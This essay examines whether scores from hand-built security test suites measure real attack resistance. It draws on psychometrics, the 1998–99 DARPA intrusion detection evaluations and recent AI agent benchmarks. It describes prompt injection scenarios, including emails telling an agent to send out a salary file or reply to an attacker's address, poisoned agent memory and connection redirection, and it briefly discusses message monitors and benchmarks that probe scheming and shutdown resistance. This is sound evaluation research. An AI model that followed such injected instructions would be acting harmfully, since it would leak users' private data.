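# Construct validity in hand-built security evaluation suites

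## What a score on a hand-built suite estimates

A security evaluation suite is a fixed set of test cases that evaluators run against a system to judge how well it withstands attack. In the late 1990s, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded well-known suites for comparing programs that detect intrusions into computer networks. Researchers now build suites for AI agents, which are language models that can read files, send messages and operate other software on a user's behalf. In many suites, the evaluators wrote the attacks themselves because they had no complete list of attacks to draw on and no data on how often each one occurs. The result is a percentage, and readers tend to take a score of 89% to mean that the system resists 89% of attacks in general. Whether that interpretation is justified is a question of *construct validity*, a concept psychologists developed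 in the 1950s for tests of intelligence and personality.

In an example test case, or *scenario*, an agent assists an office manager and has access to her mailbox, calendar and files. Its task is to go through the morning's email and list the messages that need a reply. One message, from an outsider, includes a sentence telling the agent to send the staff salary file to an outside address. Researchers call this prompt injection because the attacker slips instructions into material that the agent was only supposed to read. Under the scoring rule, the agent fails if the salary file leaves the company and passes otherwise.

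Real scenarios are more elaborate than the salary file, but they have the same elements and are scored the same way. In *ClawSafety* (2026), a suite of 120 test cases, the agent first spends 45 turns on general questions and on reading the files of a plausible workplace. The user then asks it to process emails, review meeting notes or cross-check sources, and during that task the agent encounters hostile content through exactly one channel. The evaluators run the scenarios and calculate the *attack success rate*, the fraction of attack attempts that a judge (a person, a program or another model) counts as successful.

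### The construct and the sample

Evaluators want to measure resistance to attack, but they can't observe it directly. They can only observe behavior, such as whether an agent sends a file. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a *construct* as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Resistance to attack fits this definition well enough if "people" is replaced with "systems". Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct.

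Cronbach and Meehl contrasted construct validation with two easier cases. In the first, an employer may not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but if a block test predicts something he does care about, he can measure that and compute the correlation. In the second, a tester defines a universe of items, such as the words on a spelling list, and samples systematically from it, which establishes what they called content validity. Construct validation is necessary when no such criterion or universe is accepted as entirely adequate to define the quality being measured, as is the case for hand-built security suites. Using a second test as the criterion doesn't help much, because, as Cronbach and Meehl observed of psychiatrists' ratings, the criterion is sometimes no more valid than the test.

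Construct validation treats the interpretation of a score as a hypothesis with testable consequences. If a test measures anxiety, its scores should correlate with other signs of anxiety, differ between groups that theory expects to differ, and not correlate with ambition or social class. The investigator tests these predictions and revises the interpretation if they fail. Agreement among a test's items supports its validity only if the theory of the construct predicts that they should agree, and high agreement may even lower validity. For example, if an agent always passes or fails all fifty scenarios in a suite together, the suite may contain fifty variations of a single attack.

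Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), combined the various kinds of validity into one. He treated content validity, the extent to which the test items (here, the scenarios) cover all relevant parts of the construct, as a part of construct validity and no substitute for it. He also held that validity is a property of the meaning someone gives to the scores, not of the test itself. The same scenarios can therefore be good evidence that an agent ignores instructions in emails but poor evidence that it resists attack.

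Messick named two major threats to construct validity and thought both were present in every assessment. *Construct-irrelevant variance* occurs when something other than the construct affects the score. For example, an agent that isn't capable enough to find the salary file passes the scenario above, so its incompetence counts as security. *Construct underrepresentation* occurs when the test leaves out important parts of what it is meant to measure. This second threat is more troublesome for a hand-built suite, because a missing scenario produces no odd result to investigate.

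Comparisons of many suites show omissions of this sort. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) counted which channels of attack 25 benchmark papers tested. Fourteen tested tool responses (what comes back when the agent opens a web page or a mailbox), nine tested the user's own query, and one tested the agent's persistent memory, the notes it keeps from one session to the next. None tested messages between agents. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) profiled 40 benchmarks and found nine built on interaction among several agents, but only six that probe tendencies of the agent itself, such as scheming or resistance to shutdown. The two papers use different categories, so their findings on multi-agent testing don't necessarily conflict, and both show uneven coverage. A suite that claims to test only injection through tool responses is not flawed for leaving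 out other channels, but the omission matters if someone reads its score as a measure of resistance to attack in general.

Coverage alone does not meet Messick's standard. He wrote that tasks should not only be relevant to the construct but, together, be representative of it. Survey statistics has terms for what this requires. The *target population* is the full set of attacks, with their frequencies, to which a claim is meant to apply. A *sampling frame* is a list or record from which members of that population can be drawn, as a pollster draws names from an electoral register. Evaluators who have no frame fall back on *judgement sampling*: they choose cases because an expert considers them typical or important. Messick notes that test makers have traditionally relied on expert judgement for both relevance and representativeness. But judgement sampling does not give a known probability that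 any given attack would enter the sample, and without those probabilities there is no formula for generalising from the sample to the population.

### An estimate of what?

A poll estimates the share of voters who favour a candidate. It is much less clear what an attack success rate estimates, and Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, complain that studies often leave the matter open. Their running example is jailbreaking, in which an attacker rewords a harmful request, or alters the system's settings, so that a model complies where it ought to refuse. They propose that evaluators begin with a *probabilistic threat model*, which has three components:

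- Success criteria, written *s*, which state for any request and any response whether the response really is undesirable behaviour. The criteria stand for an ideal verdict, which the judge in an actual experiment only approximates.
- A goal distribution, written 𝒟, which gives the probability of each thing that attackers might want from the system.
- Conditions, written 𝒞, which fix the attackers' resources, information and constraints. Under this head comes the question whether the attacker is *adaptive*, that is, changes the attacks in response to the system under test.

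Once evaluators have settled these, and have also said how they will combine repeated attempts, there is a definite number to estimate. Let L(P) be the system's response to a request P. For a single attempt at each goal the number is

α = Pr[ s(L(P); P) = 1 ], with P drawn from 𝒟.

Chouldechova and colleagues call α the attack success probability. The attack success rate in a results table estimates α, just as the survival rate among 300 patients estimates the survival rate in a wider group of patients. In the office example, 𝒟 would cover stealing the salary file, deleting the calendar and any other goal an attacker might have, and 𝒞 might specify that the attacker can send email but has no other access.

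These details can affect results. An earlier study compared two jailbreaking methods on the same model, Llama 2 13B, and reported success rates of 0.89 and 0.31. For the higher rate, the study drew 392 responses to each request, eight under each of 49 settings of the model, and had a scoring program pick the most promising one. For the lower rate, it drew a single response. A request that succeeds on one try in a hundred will succeed at least once in 392 independent tries with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 0.98. So the two rates estimate different quantities, and testing more requests would not have made them comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues then took the plain requests from another published study, with no jailbreak, and put each one 50 times to a smaller Llama 2 model at a high randomness setting. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests.

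The threat model also helps evaluators identify where a score has gone wrong. A *conceptual gap* is a difference between the concept people care about and the definition the evaluators adopted. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a definition that counts a response as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". Evaluators could measure that without error and still learn nothing about safety. *Measurement error* is the difference between the defined quantity α and the number the experiment produces.

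Judges are one source of measurement error. If a judge correctly labels a true success with probability TPR and labels a failed attack as a success with probability FPR, the expected score is TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where α is the true attack success rate. Suppose two systems both have α = 0.5 and the judge is 80% accurate on each. If the judge detects 90% of the successes and wrongly flags 30% of the failures on the first system, the expected score is 0.60. If it detects 76% and wrongly flags 16% on the second, the expected score is 0.46, even though the two systems are equally vulnerable.

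The test items are another source of invalidity. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten prompts that a large jailbreaking study had classed as forbidden political activities. Complying with only one would clearly have broken the policy the study had in mind, while seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless. This is a basic failure of content validity, in which items do not belong to the domain at all.

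Whether an unrepresentative choice of attacks counts as measurement error depends on whether the evaluators have declared a target population. If they have, a lopsided suite gives a biased estimate of a real quantity, which is measurement error in the strict sense. Otherwise, there is no such quantity for the score to misestimate. *Measuring GEO Visibility* (2026), a paper on measuring visibility in AI-generated answers, distinguishes cases where an external population exists in advance, so that changing the sample changes the estimate and perhaps its bias, from cases where the sample and its weights define the population, so that changing the weights changes the target. A hand-built suite with no declared population is the second kind. Its score is perfectly accurate for the population made up of its own attacks, but most readers want to know about some other population, and the score's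 error is undefined until somebody specifies which one.

### The attack mix

Suppose that somebody does say. Sort the attacks into *attack classes*, groups of attacks that one treats as a single kind. (A scheme for such sorting is a *taxonomy*, and it is external if people other than the suite's authors made it.) Let p_k be the rate at which the system fails against class k, let w_k be the share of class k in the target population, and let v_k be its share in the suite. The two sets of shares are the *attack mix* of the world and the attack mix of the suite, and each adds up to 1. Then

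target rate = Σ w_k p_k

suite score = Σ v_k p_k

error = Σ (v_k − w_k) p_k

An example with invented numbers shows how large the last line can become. The office agent faces three classes of attack and fails against them 2%, 10% and 60% of the time.

| Attack class | Failure rate | Authors' mix | Field mix | Two-class suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in an email | 2% | 50% | 20% | 50% |
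| Instructions in a shared document | 10% | 40% | 20% | 50% |
| False notes planted in the agent's memory | 60% | 10% | 60% | 0% |
| Overall failure rate | | 11% | 38.4% | 6% |

With the authors' mix of attacks, the score is 0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.1 × 60, or 11%, but the agent fails 38.4% of the time in the field. The error is −27.4 percentage points. In the formula, the surplus of email attacks adds 0.6 points, the surplus of document attacks adds 2, and the shortage of memory attacks subtracts 30. The scenarios were run and judged correctly, and the error arose because the authors thought email attacks were more typical than memory attacks.

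If they never thought of planting false notes, they would divide the suite evenly between emails and documents and publish a score of 6%. Even knowing the exact field mix would not let them correct the score, because reweighting can adjust for a class the suite underrepresents but not for one with no scenarios. Someone who knew that memory attacks make up 60% of the total, but had results for only the other two classes, could conclude that the true rate lies between 2.4% and 62.4%.

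Giving every class the same weight is still a choice of weights. *CoSec* (2026), a suite for agents that take part in online communities, has four families of attack with seven strategies each, and its documentation describes the seven as "a coverage choice" made to keep the design balanced. Balance is useful for comparing results family by family, but an overall score based on it still reflects a chosen mix of attacks. Weighting the three classes equally would give the office agent a failure rate of 24%, which matches neither the suite's figure nor the rate in the field.

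The formula gives an error of zero if the two mixes agree or if the system fails equally often against every class. More generally, the error can be no larger than half the sum of the absolute differences between the mixes, multiplied by the gap between the highest and lowest failure rates. For the authors' mix, that limit is 0.5 × 58, or 29 points, and the actual error is close to it. Evaluators could therefore ignore the weights if they had good reason to believe that failure rates hardly vary between classes. But that reason would have to cover the classes they did not test, and the suite provides no evidence about those.

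So far the example has assumed that the scenarios within a class are a fair sample of that class, but they may not be. If the system fails at rate q_k against the suite's own scenarios in class k, and at rate p_k against the class as it occurs in the world, the total error has a second term, Σ v_k (q_k − p_k). This term can remain even when the taxonomy has the right classes and weights. For example, a suite whose email injections are all crude will understate the failure rate for email, whatever share of the scenarios involve email.

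A suite can rank systems wrongly as well as misstate their absolute failure rates. Suppose a second agent has failure rates of 10%, 15% and 30%. On the suite's mix it fails 14% of the time, compared with 11% for the first agent, but in the field it fails 23% of the time, compared with 38.4% for the first. A buyer who relied on the suite would choose the agent that fails more often in the field.

Nor does it help to run more trials. With 1,000 trials and a score of 11%, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 9.1% to 12.9%. With 10,000 it runs from 10.4% to 11.6%. The true rate, 38.4%, lies far outside both, and the larger experiment is only more confident about the wrong value. Such an interval answers a narrow question, namely how much the score would vary if one drew the trials afresh from the same mix. (It is too narrow even for that purpose when the trials repeat a small number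 of scenarios that differ among themselves.)

*Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) demonstrates the effect on real conversations with language models. Users had graded every response, so the true value for the whole collection was known. The experimenters made responses that users had rejected about twice as likely to be sampled as the others, then analysed the samples as if they were random. The bias persisted as the samples grew, and the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng had named this pattern the Big Data Paradox in 2018: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." The experimenters could detect the bias because they had data on the whole population, which someone building a suite by hand does not have.

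### What benchmark authors report

The broadest evidence on how common judgement sampling is in practice comes from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed 445 papers that introduce benchmarks for language models. The review started with 46,114 papers from the proceedings of six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, covering 2018 to 2024 for three of the conferences and 2020 to 2024 for the other three. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189 papers, and a language model screened those down to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers removed the remaining unsuitable papers and coded the rest using a detailed questionnaire.

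By their count, 43.3% of the benchmarks contained items that the benchmark's authors wrote by hand, the most common source. To choose items, 55.2% relied at least in part on targeted sampling, also known as judgement sampling, in which authors define a space of tasks and pick strategically within it. Only 17.1% used any random sampling. Convenience sampling, which uses whatever data is readily available, was the sole method in 12.3% of cases. According to the results section, a further 27.0% combined it with other methods, but in the paper's recommendations 27.0% is the share of all benchmarks that used it, so the total may be 27% or 39%. Some evidence of construct validity appeared in 53.4% of the papers, though the standard was not strict, since it counted authors' suggestions that their design better captured what users intend.

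The sampling figures are less precise than their decimals suggest. Two reviewers independently coded a random subset of 46 papers, and Bean and colleagues measured their agreement with kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa averaged 0.524 across 30 questions, which is moderate, but it was 0.305 for whether authors assess the validity of their own benchmark and 0.122 for sampling method. On sampling method, the reviewers agreed on roughly 56% of the papers, where chance would give 50%, even though partly overlapping answers counted as agreement. Other reviewers might well have moved the shares by many points, but closing the gap between 55% and 17% would take a good deal of miscoding.

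The reviewed papers date from 2018 to 2024 and cover reasoning, code generation and many other topics, so the review is also not a survey of security suites specifically. It excludes suites that companies release without peer review, and the agent-security suites of 2025 and 2026 came too late to be included. Even if those newer suites all used random sampling, the problem would remain in a milder form. Random sampling, as the reviewers defined it, means defining a task space and drawing tasks from it at random. If the space contains only emails and documents, the sample will include no memory attacks, and the office agent would still score about 6%.

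## How the authors' choices shape a suite

A suite's authors build its task space themselves, in several steps. Each step may be sensible, but each changes what the score measures. The authors choose which threat to test, list the attacks they know about, leave out those that would be hard to build or score, and decide how many scenarios each attack class gets. Some then run a pilot, discard the cases that don't work as intended, and use a language model to expand a few dozen ideas into a thousand.

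The intrusion detection evaluations of 1998 and 1999 show most of these steps. MIT Lincoln Laboratory ran them for DARPA and published a partial account of its methods. In 2000, McHugh's *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* examined the laboratory's assumptions at each point of that account.

### The test bed and its aims

An intrusion detector reads network traffic or a computer's logs and raises an alarm when it finds signs of an attack. It can fail by missing an attack or by raising an alarm over something harmless. A test therefore needs both attacks and a large amount of ordinary traffic to hide them in.

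Lippmann, Fried and colleagues, in *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems*, give aims for the 1998 round that do not sit easily together. They wanted to drive improvement in the participating detectors by exposing their weaknesses, and they also wanted "unbiased measurement of current performance levels". An evaluator who is hunting for weaknesses should pile up attacks that detectors are likely to miss, however rare those attacks are. An unbiased measurement needs attacks in the proportions of some target population. (The laboratory also wanted to produce a body of data that any research group could use, as DARPA's evaluations of speech recognition had done in that field.)

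Real traffic would have removed some of the guesswork, and the laboratory considered two ways of using it. It could have recorded a working network while launching controlled attacks on it, but this would have exposed private information and might have damaged the systems. It could also have cleaned recorded traffic and inserted attacks afterwards. That would have required examining every email, file transfer and browser session for private content, and changing every user name, address and file name, and the inserted attacks might still have left artefacts. The laboratory therefore built a private network and generated everything on it.

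*A Database of Computer Attacks for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Kendall, 1999) describes this network, which used eleven computers and a router to simulate an Air Force base and the internet outside it. Two of the computers produced all the background traffic, using a modified operating system that made them appear to be hundreds of machines. Scripts simulated programmers, secretaries and managers sending mail, browsing the web and compiling programs. The team matched the traffic statistics to months of recordings from more than fifty Air Force networks, and generated some of the email using the frequencies of words and word pairs in about 10,000 real messages.

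Six research groups received seven weeks of this data with the attacks labelled, so they could tune their detectors. They then ran the detectors on two more weeks of unlabelled data and sent back lists of what they found.

### Choosing the attacks

In the first year the laboratory attacked only Unix machines, and only from outside the base. Lippmann and colleagues explain that they wanted to keep the evaluation simple and attract as many participants as possible. According to Kendall, the laboratory supplied network traffic, audit logs and file system records because the participants' detectors mostly used those. He lists processor load among the sources left out, so an attack that showed up only there would not have fit the test. Kendall's definition of a computer attack includes viruses and physical damage to hardware, but the 1998 set covered only gaining privileges, denying service to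 others and probing for weak points.

The team took particular attacks mostly from public sources, including Rootshell (a website that archived attack programs), the Bugtraq mailing list, and bulletins from security groups and software vendors. It also modelled some scenarios on transcripts of actual intrusions into Air Force systems. The resulting 32 attack types are a judgement sample, which Kendall describes as those that "one would expect to see" on an Air Force network made up mostly of Unix workstations. Public archives hold the attacks that somebody chose to publish, and intruders may not have used the same ones in the same proportions.

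Besides using attacks from the archives, the team looked for weaknesses that nobody had exploited and wrote four novel attacks. In one, a compromised machine contacted an outside server once a day, in what looked like ordinary web browsing, and received an intruder's commands in the replies. Each of the three best detectors missed all four novel attacks. This result is useful, but it covers only the attacks that one group of security researchers happened to think of.

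The work of preparing each attack, which took between a week and a month, narrowed the choice further. The team had to get the attack working on the test bed, automate it, write a procedure to verify that it had succeeded, and generate innocent traffic that used the same services, so that the presence of a service alone would not reveal the attack. An attack that would not run reliably on eleven computers was a poor candidate. McHugh points out that the network's flat layout prevented the team from directly running "smurf", a well-known attack that tricks many machines into flooding a victim with replies, although the team included a version of it.

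Leaving out attacks that are hard to build can also make a detector look good. The best detectors found about 90% of the probes in the 1998 test, or 97% with roughly eight false alarms a day. Lippmann and colleagues attribute the good results on stealthy probes partly to having left out a kind of scan that a patient intruder might well use, one that comes from several addresses, touches only two or three ports and stretches over days.

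### How many of each kind

The laboratory launched about 300 attacks in the nine weeks of data and sorted them into four classes. A *user-to-root* attack gives an ordinary user full control of a machine. A *remote-to-local* attack gives an outsider access to a machine where they have no account. The other two classes are denial of service and probes. The counts for the nine weeks come from McHugh, who took them from Kendall, and the other figures come from Lippmann and colleagues.

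| Attack class | Attacks in nine weeks | Attacks in the test weeks | Best detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to root | 114 | 38 | about 70% |
| Remote to local | 34 | 22 | below 35% |
| Denial of service | 99 | 43 | 65% |
| Probe | 64 | 17 | about 97% |

McHugh calls this spread "surely unrealistic", because probes were by far the most common attacks that people reported. He gives no figures for that claim. If he was right, the laboratory's mix would have made detectors look worse than they were. By the attack-mix formula, a hypothetical detector that achieves the best rate in every class (counting remote-to-local as 35%) would detect about 66% of attacks in the laboratory's test mix, but about 93% if probes made up 90% of attacks and the other classes kept their relative sizes.

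Few buyers would prefer the 93%, however. McHugh observes that many operators set their detectors to ignore short scans, which are frequent and seldom lead to anything serious. A score weighted by frequency in the field would mostly measure how well a detector catches events its owner does not care about. Weighting attacks by the damage they do would require damage figures, which the laboratory had not published either. McHugh reports that at a meeting of the programme's researchers, the Lincoln Laboratory group played down the overall rate, and therefore the importance of the mix, but DARPA, which funded the work, clearly wanted a single figure for comparing systems.

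The attacks were also unevenly spread over the simulated base. McHugh counted 45 attacks in the list for the test weeks on one Solaris machine, 28 on a Linux machine, 12 on a SunOS machine, 10 on a virtual Linux machine and 5 on the router. The other simulated machines received only scans. By the end of the training weeks, an alert participant could have noticed this and set the detector to watch only the few real targets, which would have cut its false alarms without making it better at recognising attacks. McHugh does not accuse anyone of doing this, and says only that it would have been easy and within the letter of the rules. In Messick's terms, the uneven spread is a source of construct-irrelevant variance, and it resulted from a decision about test equipment that had nothing to do with the threat.

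McHugh's complaint about the taxonomy is more fundamental, because the taxonomy was the justification for using so few attacks. Kendall explains that evaluators with a good taxonomy can choose "a representative subset from each group" instead of developing every possible attack. For testing a detector, this works only if the attacks in a group leave similar traces. The laboratory instead grouped attacks by the attacker's aims. Its denial-of-service class included attacks on low-level network software, on mail, web and logging services, and on the table in which a machine lists its running programs. McHugh writes that, to a detector, these had "almost nothing in common".

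The laboratory's own results support him on this class. Almost every detector missed three new denial-of-service attacks, even though one opened more than a hundred connections within minutes and another sent about 10,000 identical emails to one user. At ten false alarms a day, the best detectors caught between 63% and 93% of old attacks, depending on the class, but under 25% of new attacks in the denial-of-service and remote-to-local classes. Detection rates for probes and user-to-root attacks did not differ significantly between old and new, because the new attacks left much the same traces as the old ones. A handful of examples could therefore represent some classes but not others, and there was no way to tell which from the taxonomy.

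McHugh suggests other ways to group the attacks, such as by the network protocol they use or by whether the attacker has to complete a connection and so reveal an address. Because the laboratory scored detectors separately on each class of attack, a different grouping might have changed the detectors' ranking. He could not test this because the public reports did not give results for individual systems.

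### Traffic that nobody had validated

McHugh thought the failure to validate the background traffic was crucial, since every false alarm comes from that traffic. The laboratory had matched the synthetic traffic to real traffic in several respects, but he found no published evidence that a detector would raise false alarms at similar rates on both. Real networks carry a lot of garbage, such as malformed packets and accidental floods from badly written software, and much of it looks suspicious. As far as he could tell, the team had not considered including any of this garbage.

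The volume of traffic also troubled him. In four days of training data he examined, the average rate ranged from about 9 to 51 kilobits per second, for a base that supposedly had hundreds of workstations. A single university building with about 100 workstations averaged roughly 500 kilobits per second. The laboratory's graphs gave false alarms per day, so the figure depended on how busy the simulated base was as well as on the detector. If false alarms rise in proportion to traffic, a detector that raised ten a day on the test bed might raise a hundred or a thousand on a busy network.

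The usual remedy is a pilot study, and McHugh could find no record of one. The evaluators could have run an existing detector on real and synthetic traffic and compared the alarms. He left open whether the omission had distorted the results, answering "Perhaps and perhaps not" under the heading "Does It Matter?". He added that experimenters who work in an artificial environment have to show that the environment did not affect the outcome.

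He had one discouraging precedent from speech research, the field in which the Lincoln Laboratory group had its background. Stephen Moshier, an early researcher on programs that pick out words in recorded speech, told him that results from test collections in that field were generally invalid, because a different collection gave a different outcome. The results became stable only when the researchers made the collection much larger. This is one man's recollection about speech research, but the same risk applies to any fixed collection that its users never compare with another.

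### The laboratory's answer and the 1999 round

Lippmann, Haines and colleagues (2000) fill in part of the missing record in *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*. They designed details of the traffic, such as how often suspicious keywords appeared in mail and file transfers, to produce false-alarm rates similar to those of the Air Force's own detector in operation in 1998. This partly validates the traffic, but only for one type of detector, and one that looks for unusual behaviour and ignores keywords might react quite differently. Lippmann and colleagues also defended the low volume, about 411 megabytes a day, as typical of Air Force data from 1998.

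They did concede that the network was "not representative of an Air Force base". It was a minimal network, built to support the participating detectors and the attacks of interest. They also conceded that the false-alarm rates might not hold at any real site, and that anyone who wanted operational rates would need further measurements on restricted data.

For the 1999 evaluation, the laboratory added insider attacks, stealthy versions of the previous year's attacks, and a Windows NT machine with twelve new attacks against it. In total, the team used 58 attack types in more than 200 instances. It also gave participants two weeks of attack-free training data for detectors that learn what normal activity looks like. McHugh notes that the simulated base now had a written security policy, and that without one, whether some actions were attacks had been a matter of opinion.

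McHugh thought none of these changes "particularly substantive". He thought more highly of an addition that he and others had proposed, which required participants to explain why their systems had missed attacks. Many of the misses turned out to be deliberate. The researchers had been told to concentrate on detection methods and not on covering every attack and protocol, so they had left out the rules for many attacks. To that extent, the detection rates reflected how many rules a team had written and were weak evidence of how good its method was.

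The main result of the second round was that average detection fell from 72% for old attacks, carried out without concealment, to 19% for new ones. Lippmann and colleagues argue that the underlying finding, that detectors miss new attacks, depends relatively little on the details of the evaluation, because it rests on the traces the attacks left and an analysis of why the detectors missed them. McHugh accepts this, crediting the point to an anonymous reviewer, and adds that the laboratory could probably have reached the same finding with much less effort.

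They agree on less than they appear to. A few clear examples are enough to show that detectors miss attacks unlike those they have encountered, and it hardly matters who chose the examples. The 19% figure, however, depends on which new attacks the team invented and how much these differed from the old ones. An overall rate would also depend on the mix of attacks, which in the 1999 data was 114 old attacks carried out openly, 62 new attacks and 35 attacks in stealthy versions.

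McHugh called the project the only large-scale attempt at an objective evaluation of these systems that he knew of, and thought that funding for data validation and pilot studies might have prevented many of its deficiencies. Some researchers attributed much of their progress to the project, while others told him that between a third and a half of their total effort had gone into evaluation work that brought them little or no benefit.

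### Filtering with a pilot model

Lincoln Laboratory needed at least a week to build one attack. A small team can now generate hundreds of scenarios with a language model, so the work shifts from building scenarios to choosing which to keep. Dingeto and Leeney (2026) report how many scenarios they discarded from *AgentRedBench* and at which stage, which makes their suite unusually easy to examine.

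AgentRedBench tests agents that work with 24 business services, such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. Each scenario fixes a harmless request from the user, a type of attack, and the action that counts as success for the attacker. A language model writes new hostile text for each run and may revise it after a failure. Dingeto and Leeney, who work for the company StackOne, reasoned that leading models are already fairly good at resisting crude commands to ignore their instructions, so they looked for requests that leave a detail unspecified. For example, a user might ask the agent to reply to any urgent email without naming a recipient, and the hostile email supplies the attacker's address.

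The authors wrote seed scenarios by hand and had a small language model expand them, over nineteen rounds, into 1,731 raw scenarios. After a pilot, they kept only the scenarios in which one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had fully or partly given way to the attack at least once, which left 648. A cap of five scenarios for each combination of service and attack type reduced these to 258, and a three-hour time limit on each model's run then cut off the last 43. The published results for eight models use the remaining 215, or 12% of the raw scenarios.

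Each of these reductions affects the score differently. The cap evens out coverage, which is a choice about how to weight the score. The time limit drops scenarios for a reason unrelated to security, and does little harm if they ran in an arbitrary order. The pilot filter selects scenarios by their outcome. Dingeto and Leeney acknowledge this and call their absolute success rates an upper bound on the rates a random sample of scenarios would give.

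The gap between that upper bound and the true rate depends on why the other 1,083 scenarios failed the filter, and the paper gives two explanations. In one passage, they are the scenarios on which Haiku never gave in. In another, they were defective because they named tools that did not exist, conflicted with data already in the simulated service, or had descriptions that the attacking model could not follow. Excluding defective scenarios corrects the test without losing evidence, but excluding sound ones discards evidence that Haiku resisted. If all 1,083 were sound, Haiku gave in on 37% of the raw set during the pilot, compared with 79.5% on the final panel.

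Both accounts also conflict with the paper's totals. They apply to all 1,516 excluded scenarios (1,731 minus the final 215), but 433 of those passed the filter and were dropped later, 390 because of the cap and 43 because of the time limit. The authors plan to report separately on the excluded scenarios, which should help settle how many were sound.

Dingeto and Leeney base their argument on the ranking of the models, not on the absolute rates. The filter can distort a ranking too, at least where it involves the model that did the filtering. Suppose two models each fail 40% of scenarios, and their failures are independent. If only the scenarios that defeated the first model are kept, and its behaviour is stable, it will fail nearly all of them while the second still fails 40%. Two equally vulnerable models then appear nearly 60 points apart. In the actual results, attacks succeeded against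 Haiku 79.5% of the time and against Claude Sonnet 4.6, from the same company, 32.1% of the time. Dingeto and Leeney take this gap as evidence that training for safe behaviour is the main source of resistance. Some of the gap may come from the filter, but the filter can't explain the whole ranking, since Gemini 3 Flash did slightly worse than Haiku on scenarios picked for Haiku's failures.

The authors also used results to choose the attack mix. They describe five types of attack. In two of them, the user's request contains an explicit limit, such as an instruction to update only the description of a ticket. Every model on the panel resisted those attacks at least 98% of the time, so the authors gave them little weight. In fact, all 215 scenarios come from the other three types, with 92, 81 and 42 each. This is reasonable for comparing models, because attacks that every model resists don't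 help tell them apart, but it greatly affects the absolute attack success rate. If the two resisted types had made up two fifths of the scenarios, and the average for the rest had stayed the same, Haiku's rate would have been about 48% instead of 79.5%.

### Messages written around the detector

When a language model expands a suite, it follows instructions that reflect the authors' picture of the system under test. Gosmar and Dahl (2026), in *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems*, propose a monitor that reads the messages agents send one another and flags suspicious ones. They tested a prototype on 1,000 messages, half of them attacks, which Grok 4.7 had written from guidelines for each category. The monitor combines four fixed text patterns (one matches requests for sensitive files) with a check on the senders' behaviour and an inspection by a language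 model.

The four patterns caught 130 of the 180 attacks labelled easy and none of the 320 labelled medium or hard. Gosmar and Dahl warn that the difficulty levels were "not independent of the rule set", so this result does not by itself show the limits of simple rules. An attack's level largely tracked whether it contained the phrases that the patterns match. The guidelines also ensured that tool-abuse attacks did not match the patterns and that some harmless messages deliberately did. All 50 harmless messages that the patterns flagged contained one of these phrases.

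The patterns' overall detection rate, 26%, therefore mostly reflects the mix of attacks the authors chose. Easy attacks made up 36% of all attacks, and the patterns caught 72% of the easy ones. If 90% of the attacks had been easy, the same four patterns would have caught 65% of all attacks. Gosmar and Dahl rightly conclude that the rules might look better on naturally occurring traffic, with a higher detection rate and a lower false alarm rate.

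The authors used Grok to write the messages because it belongs to a different family from the two models that inspected them, so neither model would be judging its own text. They acknowledge that the inspecting models may still have an advantage, since text from any language model may share habits of style that make it easier for another to classify. They also had two people independently label a sample of 100 messages. The two agreed on the category of 92, all of which matched the intended label. This is good evidence that the messages are what the authors meant them to be, but it doesn't show whether attackers would send such messages.

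The format of the test cases can determine which part of a system looks useful. Nearly all the conversations in the main set were single messages, the simplest kind to generate and label. The behavioural check looks for bursts of messages and repeated probing, so it had almost nothing to detect. It caught 28 of the 500 attacks and raised no false alarms. Gosmar and Dahl then wrote a smaller set of 100 conversations of 7 to 12 turns, half of them hostile. On this set, the same check caught 40 of the 50 hostile conversations but wrongly flagged 25 of the 50 harmless ones, including every one where someone had a legitimate reason to repeat a question.

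## The case for expert-written scenarios with limited claims

An evaluator can accept all of these criticisms and still have good reason to write attacks by hand, provided the claims stay modest. Douglas Mook made a similar case for laboratory experiments in psychology in *American Psychologist* in 1983, answering critics who faulted them for unrepresentative samples and artificial settings. He argued that experimenters often do not intend to generalise to everyday life, and that an artificial finding can be interesting because it shows what can occur, "even if it rarely does". This argument is stronger in security, because an attacker who learns that something can occur will try to make it occur often.

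### What experts can supply

A new kind of system has no attack history, and evaluators who wait for one must wait until someone is harmed. Records are scarce even for widely used systems. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a paper from a security company's research lab, Kaur (2026) knew of no large public collection of real hostile traffic to language models. There may also be no validated standard to check an evaluation against. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of evaluations of a related risk, omits this usual check because no such standard exists for the properties it covers.

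Experts who know how a system operates can write scenarios for attacks that nobody has tried yet, which a log of past attacks would not contain. *CoSec* tests whether an agent that belongs to several online communities shares private information only where it should. It bases 96 of its 208 scenarios on a list of ways in which permissions change: a member joins or leaves, a role gains or loses powers, two communities merge or split, or a sharing arrangement starts or ends. In each of these scenarios, one such change takes place and somebody then tries to exploit the old permissions. In one, the agent receives a trusted notice that Liam Chen has left a budgeting group, and Liam later claims that the agent's owner had approved his use of her financial records. Across 13 combinations of model and agent software, private information leaked in 72% of the trials that followed a merger and 47% of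 those that followed a member's removal.

Other attacks leave little trace in the records people usually keep. In *COPEX*, Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2026) tested models that reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. One type of attack, in which the attacker redirects the network connection itself, succeeded in every trial against all nine models because the models cannot see the redirection. Anyone who compiled attacks from chat transcripts would probably have missed it.

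### Three suites and how their authors built them

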